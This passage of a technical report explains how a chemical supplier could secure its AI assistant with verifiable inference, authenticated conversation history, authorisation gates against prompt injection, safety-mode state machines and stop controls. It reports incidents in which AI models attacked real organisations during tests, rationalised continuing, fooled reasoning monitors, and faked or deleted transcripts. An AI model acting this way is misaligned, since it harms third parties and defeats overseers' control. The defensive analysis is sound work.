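A *zero-knowledge proof* would let the vendor prove that a reply came from particular weights without revealing them. The vendor first publishes a *commitment*, which fixes the weights but keeps them hidden. For each reply, it produces a proof that anyone can check. The user doesn't have to trust a chip maker, and there is no hardware key to steal.

The obstacle has been computational overhead. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for one run of a model with 7 billion weights. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which works on a model that has 400 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70–95 times.

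Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports that FlashProve on one H100 proves about 111 tokens per second in batches of 24 windows, each with 1,024 tokens. A batch takes nearly four minutes, an average of nine seconds per window. By default, a proof covers only the token that follows the window. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. A reply that the vendor has cut short still verifies, so a user could lose a safety warning at the end without knowing.

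Solberg's own system proves the complete reply, including where it stops. For a model with 32 billion weights and a 4,096-token sequence, the proof took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost 6.4 cents. But the proof is 135 megabytes, and it isn't zero-knowledge. About 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so the system suits only models whose weights are already public.

Both systems also change the model. Ordinary inference uses floating-point numbers with inconsistent rounding, but these proofs need exact whole-number arithmetic, so the vendor has to serve a whole-number version. In Solberg's main test, that version's most likely next token differed from the original's 13.7% of the time. In FlashProve, it differed at 7–9% of positions. Solberg tested general knowledge and arithmetic, which held up fairly well, but didn't test refusals. A refusal rate measured on the original model therefore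 can't be assumed to apply to the whole-number version, and the supplier would have to rerun its nerve agent tests on that version.

#### Proving only a sample

Song checks random pieces of the ordinary computation, with an allowance for rounding, so the model doesn't have to be changed. If at least half of the work is wrong, each check finds a fault at least half the time, so the probability that 105 checks all miss is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A vendor could generate proofs in private until one passed, but the probability of success within 2⁶⁴ attempts is only about 2⁻⁴¹.

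The checks are less effective against smaller amounts of cheating. Under the default settings, a vendor can get just under half of the computation wrong, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth requires 691 checks in place of every 105, which multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6.

Song chose the defaults to catch vendors who want to save money. They are sensible for that purpose but give little protection to a refusal. Someone who forces a 400-word reply to begin "Sure, here are the steps" changes about 1% of it, and the model may then write the rest of the instructions without further tampering. Song states that the system does not try to prevent small changes to the output.

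### Which proof to ask for

| Method | What a pass shows | Reported cost | Whom or what the user trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested guardrail (Jin and colleagues) | This guardrail program handled this reply | 25–38% more delay | The cloud provider and any outside model services |
| Attested audit (*Attestable Audits*) | The model that answered has this test score | 48 times the GPU price, in a prototype without GPUs | The hardware maker and whoever wrote the test |
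| Statistical test (*API-TAIL*) | The service probably isn't replacing many replies | Under $0.16 and a few GPU minutes per 200 replies | The vendor's inability to spot the test |
| Recomputation (*TOPLOC*) | This reply matches the claimed model, allowing for rounding | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, plus a rerun | An auditor with the weights and the conversation |
| Zero-knowledge proof (FlashProve) | The checked token follows from the committed weights | 70–95 times ordinary processing | The cryptography and the checking software |

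For a service that answers customers in seconds, attestation is the only one of these methods that can cover both the model and the guardrail for every reply today. The supplier should ask for both to run in TEEs on a cloud company's premises, and for the signed document to include both sets of weights and the system prompt. If the model is open, a monthly statistical test costs almost nothing and might reveal a substitution hidden by a forged attestation, because the test doesn't depend on the hardware.

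## Checking that the context is authentic

The supplier's agent might place an order because a forged note says that a safety officer has approved it, even if the agent's model is intact. Attestation would show that the right model and guardrail handled the request, but not that the note was forged.

### What the agent reads

Each part of the context has a different writer, and a change to any of them could defeat a safety behaviour:

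| What the model reads | Who writes it | Who else could change it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The supplier's safety team | Anyone who can edit the policy store | Refusal: new instructions permit restricted chemistry |
| Earlier turns | The user and the model | Anyone who can edit the stored conversation | Refusal: a false approval makes a dangerous request look authorised |
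| Stored reasoning | The model | The software that stores and returns it | Refusal: the model continues from a conclusion it never reached |
| Tool results | The tool, or a database or website behind it | Whoever controls the database or website | Mode change: a restricted chemical appears as an ordinary one, so nothing triggers restricted mode |
| Memory | The agent, in earlier sessions | Anyone whose text the agent saved | Mode change: a false note that a customer is trusted keeps the session in normal mode |
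| Retrieved documents | Manufacturers, scientists or staff | Anyone who can edit the document or the search index | Context check: text from a stranger passes as an instruction from staff |

The supplier can authenticate whatever its own systems write, such as the system prompt and the stored turns. For a web page, it can usually record only the address its tool fetched the text from and the time. The supplier also has to protect the chat template, which marks who wrote each part of the model's input.

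### Authenticating a message

Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes a gateway that checks who sent each message before an agent can act on it. The check has four steps:

1. The user's software collects the user's identity, the session number, a hash of the message, a fresh nonce and the time.
2. It writes these in a *canonical encoding*, a fixed format that always turns the same fields into the same bytes.
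3. It computes a message authentication code over those bytes with the user's secret key.
4. The gateway recomputes the code. It rejects the message if the codes differ, if the time is more than 300 seconds out, or if it has seen the nonce before.

The encoding must also keep different messages distinct. If the software just joined the fields, turn 1 with the text "2 litres" and turn 12 with the text " litres" would both become "12 litres" and get the same code. The nonce and the time limit prevent *replay*, in which someone sends a genuine message again. Without them, an attacker could copy a valid order for acetone and submit it every day.

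A separate program has to check that messages are authentic, because the model receives only text, and a claim that a message is verified looks the same whether or not it is true. In Kodathala's design, this program is a gateway on a different machine, and the agent has no credentials for it. The first verified message ties the session to one user, and every tool call must cite that user's latest verified message. If a web page claims that the owner approved a purchase, the gateway still applies the current user's permissions.

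Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attack scenarios based on real agent incidents. Among the models that completed the evaluation, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused only half of the attacks. With the gateway in place, no attack succeeded against any of the 15 models, and the gateway took at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision. On a separate banking benchmark, it blocked all seven tool calls that served the attacker, but also one legitimate payment to a new recipient.

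The test covered only eight scenarios, and the gateway protects only the calls that pass through it. When Kodathala left two agent programs' built-in file, shell and web tools switched on, the model used those tools and never called the gateway. The supplier would therefore have to remove every other route to its ordering system. The identity check is also much weaker if the attacker is the current user, or if injected text contains a request for something the current user is allowed to do.

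### A two-turn example

Authenticating new messages does not protect the conversation once it is in a database. To protect the stored conversation, the supplier's conversation service can compute a code for each turn when storing it. The code covers the turn's text, source, position and session. From the second turn on, it also covers the previous turn's code, which links the turns together.

Suppose a user asks for five litres of acetone, and the assistant replies, "A safety officer must approve this order." An intruder who can write to the database, but does not have the key, changes "must approve" to "has approved". Before the model reads the history again, the service recomputes both codes:

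| Turn | Source | Text now in the database | Stored code | Recomputed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | Please order 5 litres of acetone. | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Assistant | A safety officer has approved this order. | b094 | d35f |

These codes are invented, and real ones are much longer. The second pair does not match, so the service withholds the history from the model and blocks the order. The check would also fail if the intruder relabelled the user as a safety officer, swapped the two turns or copied them into another session.

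However, if the intruder deletes turn 2, turn 1 still has a valid code. The intruder could also restore an old copy of the whole conversation from before the guardrail flagged it. A 300-second limit would not work here because customers may return to a conversation after a week. The service therefore needs to store the latest turn number and code where the intruder cannot change them, and compare them with the history. Old, validly signed models create the same rollback problem.

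The codes also protect a turn only after the service computes them. If malware on the user's laptop changes the order before the laptop authenticates it, every later check passes.

### Who keeps the history

A conversation's history is easier to protect if the company that runs the model also stores it. The customer's software, called the *client*, then sends only the new message and a conversation number, so the customer cannot rewrite earlier turns. The company's staff or an intruder on its servers still could. Customers also have to let the company keep their data.

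In the other arrangement, the company stores nothing between requests, so the client sends the whole history with each one. Anyone who controls the client can change any turn, unless the company can recognise its own earlier output.

Providers have started to make one part of that output, the model's reasoning, recognisable. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* describes encrypted reasoning for customers who can't let the company hold the conversation, including those in its zero data retention programme. These customers can receive the reasoning in encrypted form and return it in later turns. Encryption stops them from reading the text, but a system also needs authentication to detect changes.

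According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude's reasoning arrives in blocks, each with a signature field that holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. When the client sends a block back, Anthropic uses this field to verify that Claude produced it. The client sees at most a summary of the reasoning and cannot edit, reorder or partly remove the consecutive reasoning blocks in the latest reply.

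A genuine block could still end up in the wrong conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that newer Claude models therefore tie each block to the system prompt, the tool list and every earlier message. If any of these changes, the developer can choose whether the request fails with an error or goes ahead without the affected blocks. Each block is also tied to the models that can read it and, for some models, to the customer's account. The check on earlier context applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on several other models it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026.

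Anthropic introduced this check to hinder *distillation*, which here means training another model on Claude's output without permission. Anthropic did not design it to protect refusals, and it has gaps when used for that purpose. A developer can still send an edited history by dropping the affected blocks, and the check does not cover turns that aren't followed by a reasoning block.

The check could still alert the supplier to tampering, because the next request may fail if an intruder edits an old turn in the supplier's database. The supplier should choose the error over the silent drop and investigate each error. Some will be false alarms, because summarising old turns or changing the tools can also trigger the error. If the supplier reaches Claude through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different providers, enforcement depends on which provider serves the request.

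Google's Gemini models have a similar feature with a narrower check. According to Google's *Thought Signatures*, a client that uses tools with Gemini 3 must return an encrypted signature for each step of the current turn, or the request fails. Google does not validate signatures from earlier turns, and it lets developers skip the check when they bring in history from another model. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* gives better tool use as the reason for the stricter rules in Gemini 3. The feature does not prove that a conversation is genuine, so the supplier still needs its own codes over every turn.

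### When every action is safe but the mission has changed

A guardrail that checks only for danger can miss a forged instruction. If text on a web page persuades the agent to send the acetone to a different address, the order is no more hazardous than before, but the customer didn't request the change of address.

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) studies this problem in robots. In its main example, a hospital robot has to carry medicine to Nurse Station 101. Its camera picks up a notice saying that the station is closed and that packages should go to Station 103. The new route involves no collision or excessive speed, so it passes a physical safety check. Even if the notice is genuine, a notice on a wall has no authority to change the destination.

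The proposed defence starts with a signed mission. Before the robot moves, software turns the operator's request into a structured list of permitted actions, objects, places and limits, with an expiry time and a nonce. The operator confirms the list and signs it. Two gates then check every action the language model proposes:

- The *authorisation gate* checks that the signature is valid and that the action falls within the mission.
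- The *safety gate* checks that the action is physically safe in the robot's current surroundings.

The robot acts only if both gates accept. KNOX similarly compares an agent's actions with a plan made before outside text could influence it, but in the robot's system a person signs the limits. If Station 101 really is closed, the operator can sign a new mission.

The system also gives each piece of information a *provenance label*, which records its source, such as the operator, a trusted sensor, the camera, a retrieved document, memory or the model itself. Rules then specify which sources may change which fields. For example, a trusted sensor can update the robot's position, but text in a camera image can't update its destination. This is more precise than trusting or distrusting the whole prompt, because one prompt usually contains text from several sources. The surrounding software has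 to assign the labels, since a deceived model could mislabel the text that deceived it.

Chepuri and Srivastava first wrote 11 unauthorised actions that were physically safe. The safety gate alone accepted all 11, as intended. Both gates together blocked all 11 and accepted seven legitimate actions. The researchers then had two language models plan missions, with injected text meant to change the missions. Some attacks used fixed wording, while in others, a different model revised the wording after each attempt.

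| Planning model | Plans changed by fixed attacks | Plans changed by revised attacks | Unauthorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 of 60 | 12 of 60 | 23 of 23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50 of 60 | 36 of 60 | 86 of 86 |

The authorisation gate blocked all 109 unauthorised actions, even though Qwen followed the injected text far more often than Claude did. This is good evidence that the defence doesn't depend on how well the model resists injected text. It is weaker evidence about robots in use, because the tests checked actions proposed in software, not a robot carrying them out. The tests also included only seven legitimate actions, too few to estimate how often the gate would block useful work.

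An early run also exposed a mistake in the mission. The robot was supposed to return to base only if its battery was low, but the signed policy left out that condition. A signature cannot supply a limit that the operator forgot to include, so the gate accepted an unwanted return. After the researchers added the condition, the gate rejected the same action.

### When an insider changes the prompt

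The supplier's safety team can write anything into the system prompt, and an authentication code computed afterwards will be valid. xAI had this kind of problem with Grok twice in 2025.

In February, Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation (Fortune, 2025). Users found the instruction because they could read the prompt.

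The change behind Grok's "white genocide" replies followed in May and circumvented xAI's code review. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said the change was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and violated internal policies. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub and, according to Cheddar, to set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

These accounts come from xAI, which doesn't explain how someone got around the review. They suggest that the server accepted a prompt without proof that a second person had approved it. The supplier can require two signatures on every prompt, one from its author and one from a reviewer, and have the server check both before loading it. A prompt that skips the review then won't load, as long as nobody can use both keys or turn off the check.

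Publishing prompts lets outsiders spot a bad change, as they did in February. This works only if the published prompt is the one in use, so the server should attest to the hash of the prompt it loaded.

Requiring two signatures on an update would not stop a mistake that both signers miss, because the server would still load the update. In July 2025, Grok posted Nazi references, and xAI blamed its own faulty update to the code around the model, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. To catch such a mistake, the company has to test how the model behaves with the new code before release.

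### Authentic but false

Authentication shows who wrote something and that nobody changed it afterwards. The writer may still be wrong.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how a false statement in a genuine prompt contributed to attacks on real organisations. Anthropic had given Claude models exercises that required them to break into a practice machine and find hidden information. The prompt said that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet, and neither Anthropic nor the company that ran the exercises knew.

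Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, where it stayed for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. If Anthropic had authenticated the prompts, every check would have passed, because the prompts were exactly what Anthropic had written.

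In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had false information. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It now thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had been reckless about possible harm.

For some of the evidence, researchers reran the models from points within the incidents and changed what they saw. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the signs were unambiguous. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised it. Accurate context might therefore have prevented some of the harm, but it would not have reliably stopped Mythos 5.

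Anthropic later built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such an action only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because it was in fact simulated, the 30% is hard to interpret.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The testers had deliberately given it internet access.

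A valid signature on a model's reasoning, like one on a prompt, shows where the text came from but not whether it is true. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and a signature would have shown only that Mythos 5 wrote this. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

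Where possible, a system should check a fact directly instead of relying on someone's statement. Before a test like Anthropic's, a program can try every route to the internet and block the test from starting if one works. Anthropic lists a check like this among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. Similarly, the supplier can look up a customer's licence when the customer places an order, since a signed note from last year may no longer be true.

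### Instructions inside genuine documents

A manufacturer's safety data sheet can be authentic and still contain text written to direct the agent. Someone may have tampered with the sheet before the manufacturer signed it, or the manufacturer may have copied a paragraph from elsewhere, and the signature would verify in both cases. Even a legitimate instruction such as "discard all remaining stock" may be meant for the manufacturer's staff rather than the supplier's agent.

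The supplier should therefore treat the sheet as information about a chemical, whoever signed it. In its advice on preserved thinking, Anthropic recommends sending files only as tool results if the user wouldn't expect Claude to trust them, which keeps the files separate from the user's instructions. A provenance label can preserve this separation in the ordering tool, so that text from a data sheet can't change a quantity or an address.

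These measures limit what a deceived model can do, but they do not stop the deception, as Kodathala acknowledges about the gateway. If a false line in a data sheet leads the assistant to recommend mixing two chemicals that react violently, there is no tool call for an authorisation gate to block. The user's safety then depends on whether the model or the guardrail detects the danger.

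## Switching safety modes

When the guardrail flags a conversation, the supplier's mode controller should move the session from normal to restricted. The supplier shouldn't rely on adding "you are now in restricted mode" to the prompt, because the model might ignore that sentence or believe a forged note that restricted mode is over. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) similarly suggests putting a gateway between AI agents and the laboratory instruments they control, because prompts can't enforce limits and no change to the agent's code can lift a restriction enforced at the gateway.

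The supplier should likewise treat its safety modes as a *state machine* outside the model. A state machine is a set of states with fixed rules for moving between them.

### States and transitions

In normal mode, the assistant answers questions and places orders. In restricted mode, it answers questions under a stricter guardrail, but the ordering tool rejects every order. In stopped mode, the model produces nothing, and users see a fixed page with safety data sheets and an emergency phone number. A mode can be set for one session or for the whole service, and if the two differ, the stricter one applies.

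| From | To | Trigger | Who may order it | If evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Restricted | The guardrail flags the session, or a stored turn fails its check | The guardrail, the agent or any member of staff | Restrict |
| Normal or restricted | Stopped | The weights in memory don't match their hash, or an order goes through in restricted mode | The integrity checker or any on-call engineer | Stop |
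| Restricted | Normal | A safety officer has reviewed the session | A safety officer | Stay restricted |
| Stopped | Restricted | Staff have fixed the cause, and every check passes | Two people, one of them a safety officer | Stay stopped |

Few people can relax a restriction, because doing so by mistake could let a dangerous chemical be mailed. Almost anyone can tighten one, since a mistake there usually just loses a sale. The assistant cannot switch directly from stopped to normal, so staff can watch it for a while after a repair before it places orders.

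*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting what agents are doing, has a similar set of states, including "sandboxed", "quarantined" and "under review". The agent, a guardrail or an operator can set them. It is sensible to let all three tighten restrictions, but an agent shouldn't be able to end its own quarantine, because it may have been deceived.

In *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, a stopped session can never resume. This rule would suit a single conversation with the supplier's assistant, but the supplier needs a way to restart the whole service. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes suspending an agent from retiring it and keeps the audit records in both cases.

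Approvals complicate the state machine because the mode can change while an action awaits approval. Suppose a safety officer receives an order for approval at 2:00, the guardrail restricts the session at 2:05, and the officer approves the order at 2:10. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, re-evaluates a deferred action when the approval arrives, using the policy and state at that moment. Under this design, the supplier's tool would reject the order. If *Faramesh* cannot produce a valid record of a decision, it denies the action.

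### What each transition relies on

Before a session changes mode, the controller has to verify that the triggering flag came from the guardrail, and the ordering tool has to verify the controller's command. In the supplier's original design, the controller and the tool share a secret key, so anyone who steals it can forge commands. If the controller signs its commands instead, the tool holds no key that can forge them. The tool can also require the safety officer's signature to return a session to normal, so that an intruder in the controller could restrict sessions but not lift the restrictions.

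Commands also need protection against replay. If an officer clears a session on Monday and the guardrail flags it again on Tuesday, an attacker could resend Monday's command. Each command therefore needs a number, and the tool should reject any command whose number isn't higher than the last one it accepted. The tool has to store that last number through a restart, or the attacker can reset it by crashing the tool.

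The agent must also have no way to reach the controller. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) borrows a principle from industrial emergency stops, in which the ability to halt a process sits outside the process. *enclawed* only partly follows this principle. Its controller is separate, but the agent pauses between actions only if its code calls a function that checks for a pause. The supplier avoids this weakness by having the ordering tool enforce the mode.

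### Confirming that a stop worked

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether the stop controls in six popular agent frameworks prevent actions, and found that none fully did. Five of the frameworks could pause for human approval before an action. In all five, if the agent planned two actions in the same step and only one needed approval, the other could go ahead during the pause. For example, an agent might wait for permission to order a chemical while it emails the manufacturer to ship it. Some frameworks also let an action finish after reporting that they had cancelled the run.

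Khan then ran real models on unmodified frameworks, and in 215 of 1,200 runs an action went ahead despite the pause. On more natural customer-service tasks, models usually made their changes one at a time, so the fault could rarely occur. Routing every action through an external gate blocked every violation Khan had measured and added about a millisecond per change.

The supplier's late-restriction problem needs the same remedy. The ordering tool should check the mode when an order arrives and again at the *commit point*, the last moment when it can still withdraw the order. After each restriction, a monitoring program can place a harmless test order in the session and confirm that the tool rejects it.

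*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of them, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, harmful agents mostly lacked a technical means of stopping them, while economic and informational harms mostly lacked a legal or institutional one.

### Heartbeats

Counters don't help if an attacker blocks a restriction command, because the tool never receives it. Permission to operate normally should therefore expire automatically.

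A *heartbeat* is a short message that a component sends at regular intervals to show it is still running. Every 0.3 seconds, the ordering tool could send the controller a fresh random number, and the controller would reply with a signed message containing that number and the current mode. The tool would treat "normal" as valid for 0.95 seconds after sending the number, then restrict itself unless a newer reply had arrived. If someone crashed the controller or cut the connection just after a flag, orders would still stop within the one second the supplier promised.

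This design needs a timer that runs at the right speed, but the tool's clock doesn't have to be correct. If the message expired at a specific clock time, an attacker could keep an old permission valid by setting the tool's clock back.

A short validity period also causes false alarms. Suppose the network loses one exchange in 1,000 at random. With 288,000 exchanges a day, a tool that restricted itself after one loss would do so about 288 times a day. Requiring two losses in a row would reduce this to once every three and a half days, and requiring three, as here, to about once in nine and a half years. The last figure is too optimistic because real losses come in bursts. For example, a two-second network fault would restrict every session.

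A component can also keep sending heartbeats while failing at its job. A guardrail with the fault Cloudflare reported in October might send them on time and still miss unsafe topics. To detect this, the supplier can have the guardrail screen a known dangerous sentence every few seconds and send its heartbeat only if it flags the sentence.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

Aerospace engineers have a standard way to take control from a complex system they can't fully verify. In the *Simplex architecture*, which Sha described in 2001, a complex controller normally operates the machine while a simple, verified one stands by. When a monitor detects that the machine is nearing the edge of its safe range, a switch hands control to the simple controller. *GURU* (2026) describes uses of this approach, called *runtime assurance*, in flight control and spacecraft. *Assuring Learning-Enabled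 Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it for systems with learned parts, because tests before deployment can't cover everything those parts will do.

The supplier's simple controller could be an ordinary order form, with no language model behind it, that accepts only orders covered by the customer's licence. A second copy of the same model would be a poor substitute. *GURU* notes that identical copies share software faults, a major concern in nuclear plants, where the established defence is to use different designs.

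The supplier can replace the model without repeating the whole safety argument, because that argument is about the gate and the fallback. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) worked out the conditions for this in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*: every action must pass through the gate, and every action the gate permits must leave the fallback usable. Switching to the order form, for example, can't recover a chemical that a courier has already collected.

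Retries can also defeat a gate that looks accurate. Suppose the gate wrongly admits 5% of dangerous actions, and the agent proposes another whenever it gets a rejection. If the gate's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one dangerous action gets through in ten attempts is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

In 50 attempts it is 92%. The agent needn't be malicious, since planning software normally retries after a rejection. Wan and colleagues propose having the gate determine every permitted action without relying on the agent's proposals, and limiting the chance that any of them is dangerous.

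*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) uses a cruder rule with language models, halting the agent at the fourth refusal in a row. With the same 5% error rate, at least one of four attempts succeeds about 19% of the time. An agent could reset the count by taking a harmless action between refusals, so the supplier should count all refusals in a session.

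Runtime assurance suits the ordering tool much better than the conversation. The supplier can define permitted orders by substance, quantity and licence, just as engineers can define an aircraft's safe range by its speed and height, but nobody has a comparable definition of safe text. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) considers it an open question how to adapt runtime assurance methods to agents whose failures come from errors in reasoning.

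### Failing closed or failing open

Suppose the supplier requires five checks: the weights hash, the guardrail, the conversation codes, the mode controller and the log. Each is available 99.9% of the time, their outages are independent, and the whole service stops if any one is missing. The service is then available for:

0.999⁵ ≈ 99.5% of the time

The remaining 0.5% is about 44 hours of downtime a year, compared with about nine hours for a single check. Running all five checks on one machine would make their outages overlap and reduce the total, but one fault could then disable every check at once. A second, independent copy of each check would cut the downtime to under three minutes a year. In practice the copies would share some faults, so the supplier should expect more downtime than that.

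Failing open seems to add little risk by comparison. With the earlier failure rates of 2% for the model and 10% for the guardrail, 0.2% of harmful requests succeed. If the guardrail is down 0.1% of the time and replies go out unscreened during those outages, the average rises only to 0.2018%.

But that average assumes harmful requests arrive at random times. An attacker who can crash the guardrail, or who notices that it is down, will send requests during the outage and succeed ten times as often. The supplier should fail open only for requests where an attacker gains nothing from the missing check, such as looking up whether acetone is in stock.

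Failing closed can also hurt people. A chemist who has just spilled something needs advice even if the log is down. Chepuri and Srivastava, whose robots reject ordinary actions whenever the authorisation gate fails, suggest using a separate policy to approve a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force or calling for help. The supplier's fixed page of safety data sheets serves the same purpose. Chepuri and Srivastava also warn against failing open by accident, for example when a controller executes the model's raw command because the gate has crashed.

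In June 2026, Anthropic failed closed on a large scale. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that on 12 June the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days later. The missing check was a legal requirement rather than a safety measure, but the lack of a finer control had the same effect as it would have had for a safety check.

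The suspension also shows how an outsider can confirm a mode change. Willison (2026) had a script send "hi" to Fable 5 about once a minute. The script got a reply at 6:57:59 p.m. Pacific time and an error at 6:59:00, so the change took effect for that one account between those times.

### Graded restriction and false triggers

The service can keep running when some checks are missing. If only the weights hash and guardrail checks can stop the supplier's assistant, and the other three only block orders, the assistant is unavailable for about 17.5 hours a year instead of 44. Customers still can't order through it for 44 hours, but they can ask questions for most of that time.

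Anthropic varies its restrictions by topic. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system tells the user and sends the request to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that they would miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic says the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average at launch. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August the company cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Loosening a classifier relaxes a restriction for every user, so the supplier should require at least as much approval for that as for returning one session to normal.

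Automatic restrictions also give attackers a way to deny service to other people. *Optional Traps* (2026) tested a server that offered fake credentials and cut off any agent that used one. Three attacking agents lost access within a minute of receiving the fake credentials, and the server denied their 58 later requests. In another test, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its prompt but lost access too, after finding and using a fake one.

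Someone could cause this deliberately, perhaps by hiding guardrail-triggering text in a web page that the supplier's agent reads. The supplier can limit the damage by restricting only the affected session, as *Optional Traps* did with individual agents, and by requiring stronger evidence before it stops the whole service. Escalators involve the same trade-off. Perez notes that anyone may press the stop button, as an emergency requires, but a needless stop can injure riders.

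### One model with different safeguards

The right mode can also depend on who is asking. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products, released on 9 November, that share an underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone. Organisations with a legitimate need in either field can apply for Mythos 5.2.

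Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access for security work: one for defence, one for authorised attacks on a company's own systems, and one for testing critical infrastructure such as power grids. Some uses, including extortion and mass destruction of data, remain banned at every level.

The rules work much like a state machine that fails closed. After a company that uses Claude through Anthropic's developer console is approved, an administrator must still switch on access for a particular workspace, which stays inactive until it meets the security requirements. At the first level, keys must expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 the programme will not accept them. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies.

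The middle level allows up to 75 users. If a company adds a 76th, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. A careless administrator could therefore cut off a security team during an incident.

Because Fable and Mythos share a model, a hash of the weights can't show which safeguards applied to a reply. A signed statement about the reply would also have to name the safeguard settings and the customer's level of access. Safety also depends on the security of customer accounts, since anyone who steals an account with weaker safeguards gets those safeguards too. Mistakes in the settings can also disable safeguards, as happened when an internal flag switched off Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers.

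### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems during cybersecurity tests that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet. According to its technical report, OpenAI ran the tests without its production safeguards to measure what the models could do. The models were in effect in a very permissive safety mode, with no production system prompt, no classifiers to block dangerous cyber tasks, and no second model to review risky actions.

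Afterwards, OpenAI tested how often a model would compromise systems outside its task. The production system prompt and harness (the software that runs the model as an agent) reduced this tendency, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. The result is preliminary and comes from OpenAI's own experiments, which don't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the harness. But if it is roughly right, the same weights can be far more dangerous in one mode than in another. A company that needs a permissive mode for testing should allow it only while an independent check confirms that the system is isolated, and stop the test if the check fails.

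OpenAI had chances to stop testing earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The on-call staff who investigated the alert advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found a more serious compromise and took the affected service offline. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood why it mattered that the agents were communicating with one another. The leaders seem to have repaired the faults they knew about without establishing that the agents' behaviour was safe.

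Under the new rules, the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. OpenAI is also building a system to end tests automatically if nobody answers. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, so a 30-minute limit would have been soon enough in that case. A 30-minute wait would be too slow for the supplier, whose orders go through in seconds, so the supplier should restrict the session before investigating.

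After the order to stop, OpenAI staff had reported by 23 July that all work involving the main model's family was shut down, but on 29 July the company found another version still running and shut it down too. An operator needs a complete list of copies to confirm that every one has stopped. OpenAI is developing tools to find and halt tests across the company by type of task or agent.

OpenAI also plans to specify who may pause work and who must approve restarting it. The law offers little guidance on approving a restart. Perez examined 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven had binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully specified when it may start again.

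## Building a tamper-evident log of safety decisions

Some of the agents in OpenAI's July incident tried to fake, edit or delete parts of the transcripts of what they had done. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites this finding from an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, which also found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board.

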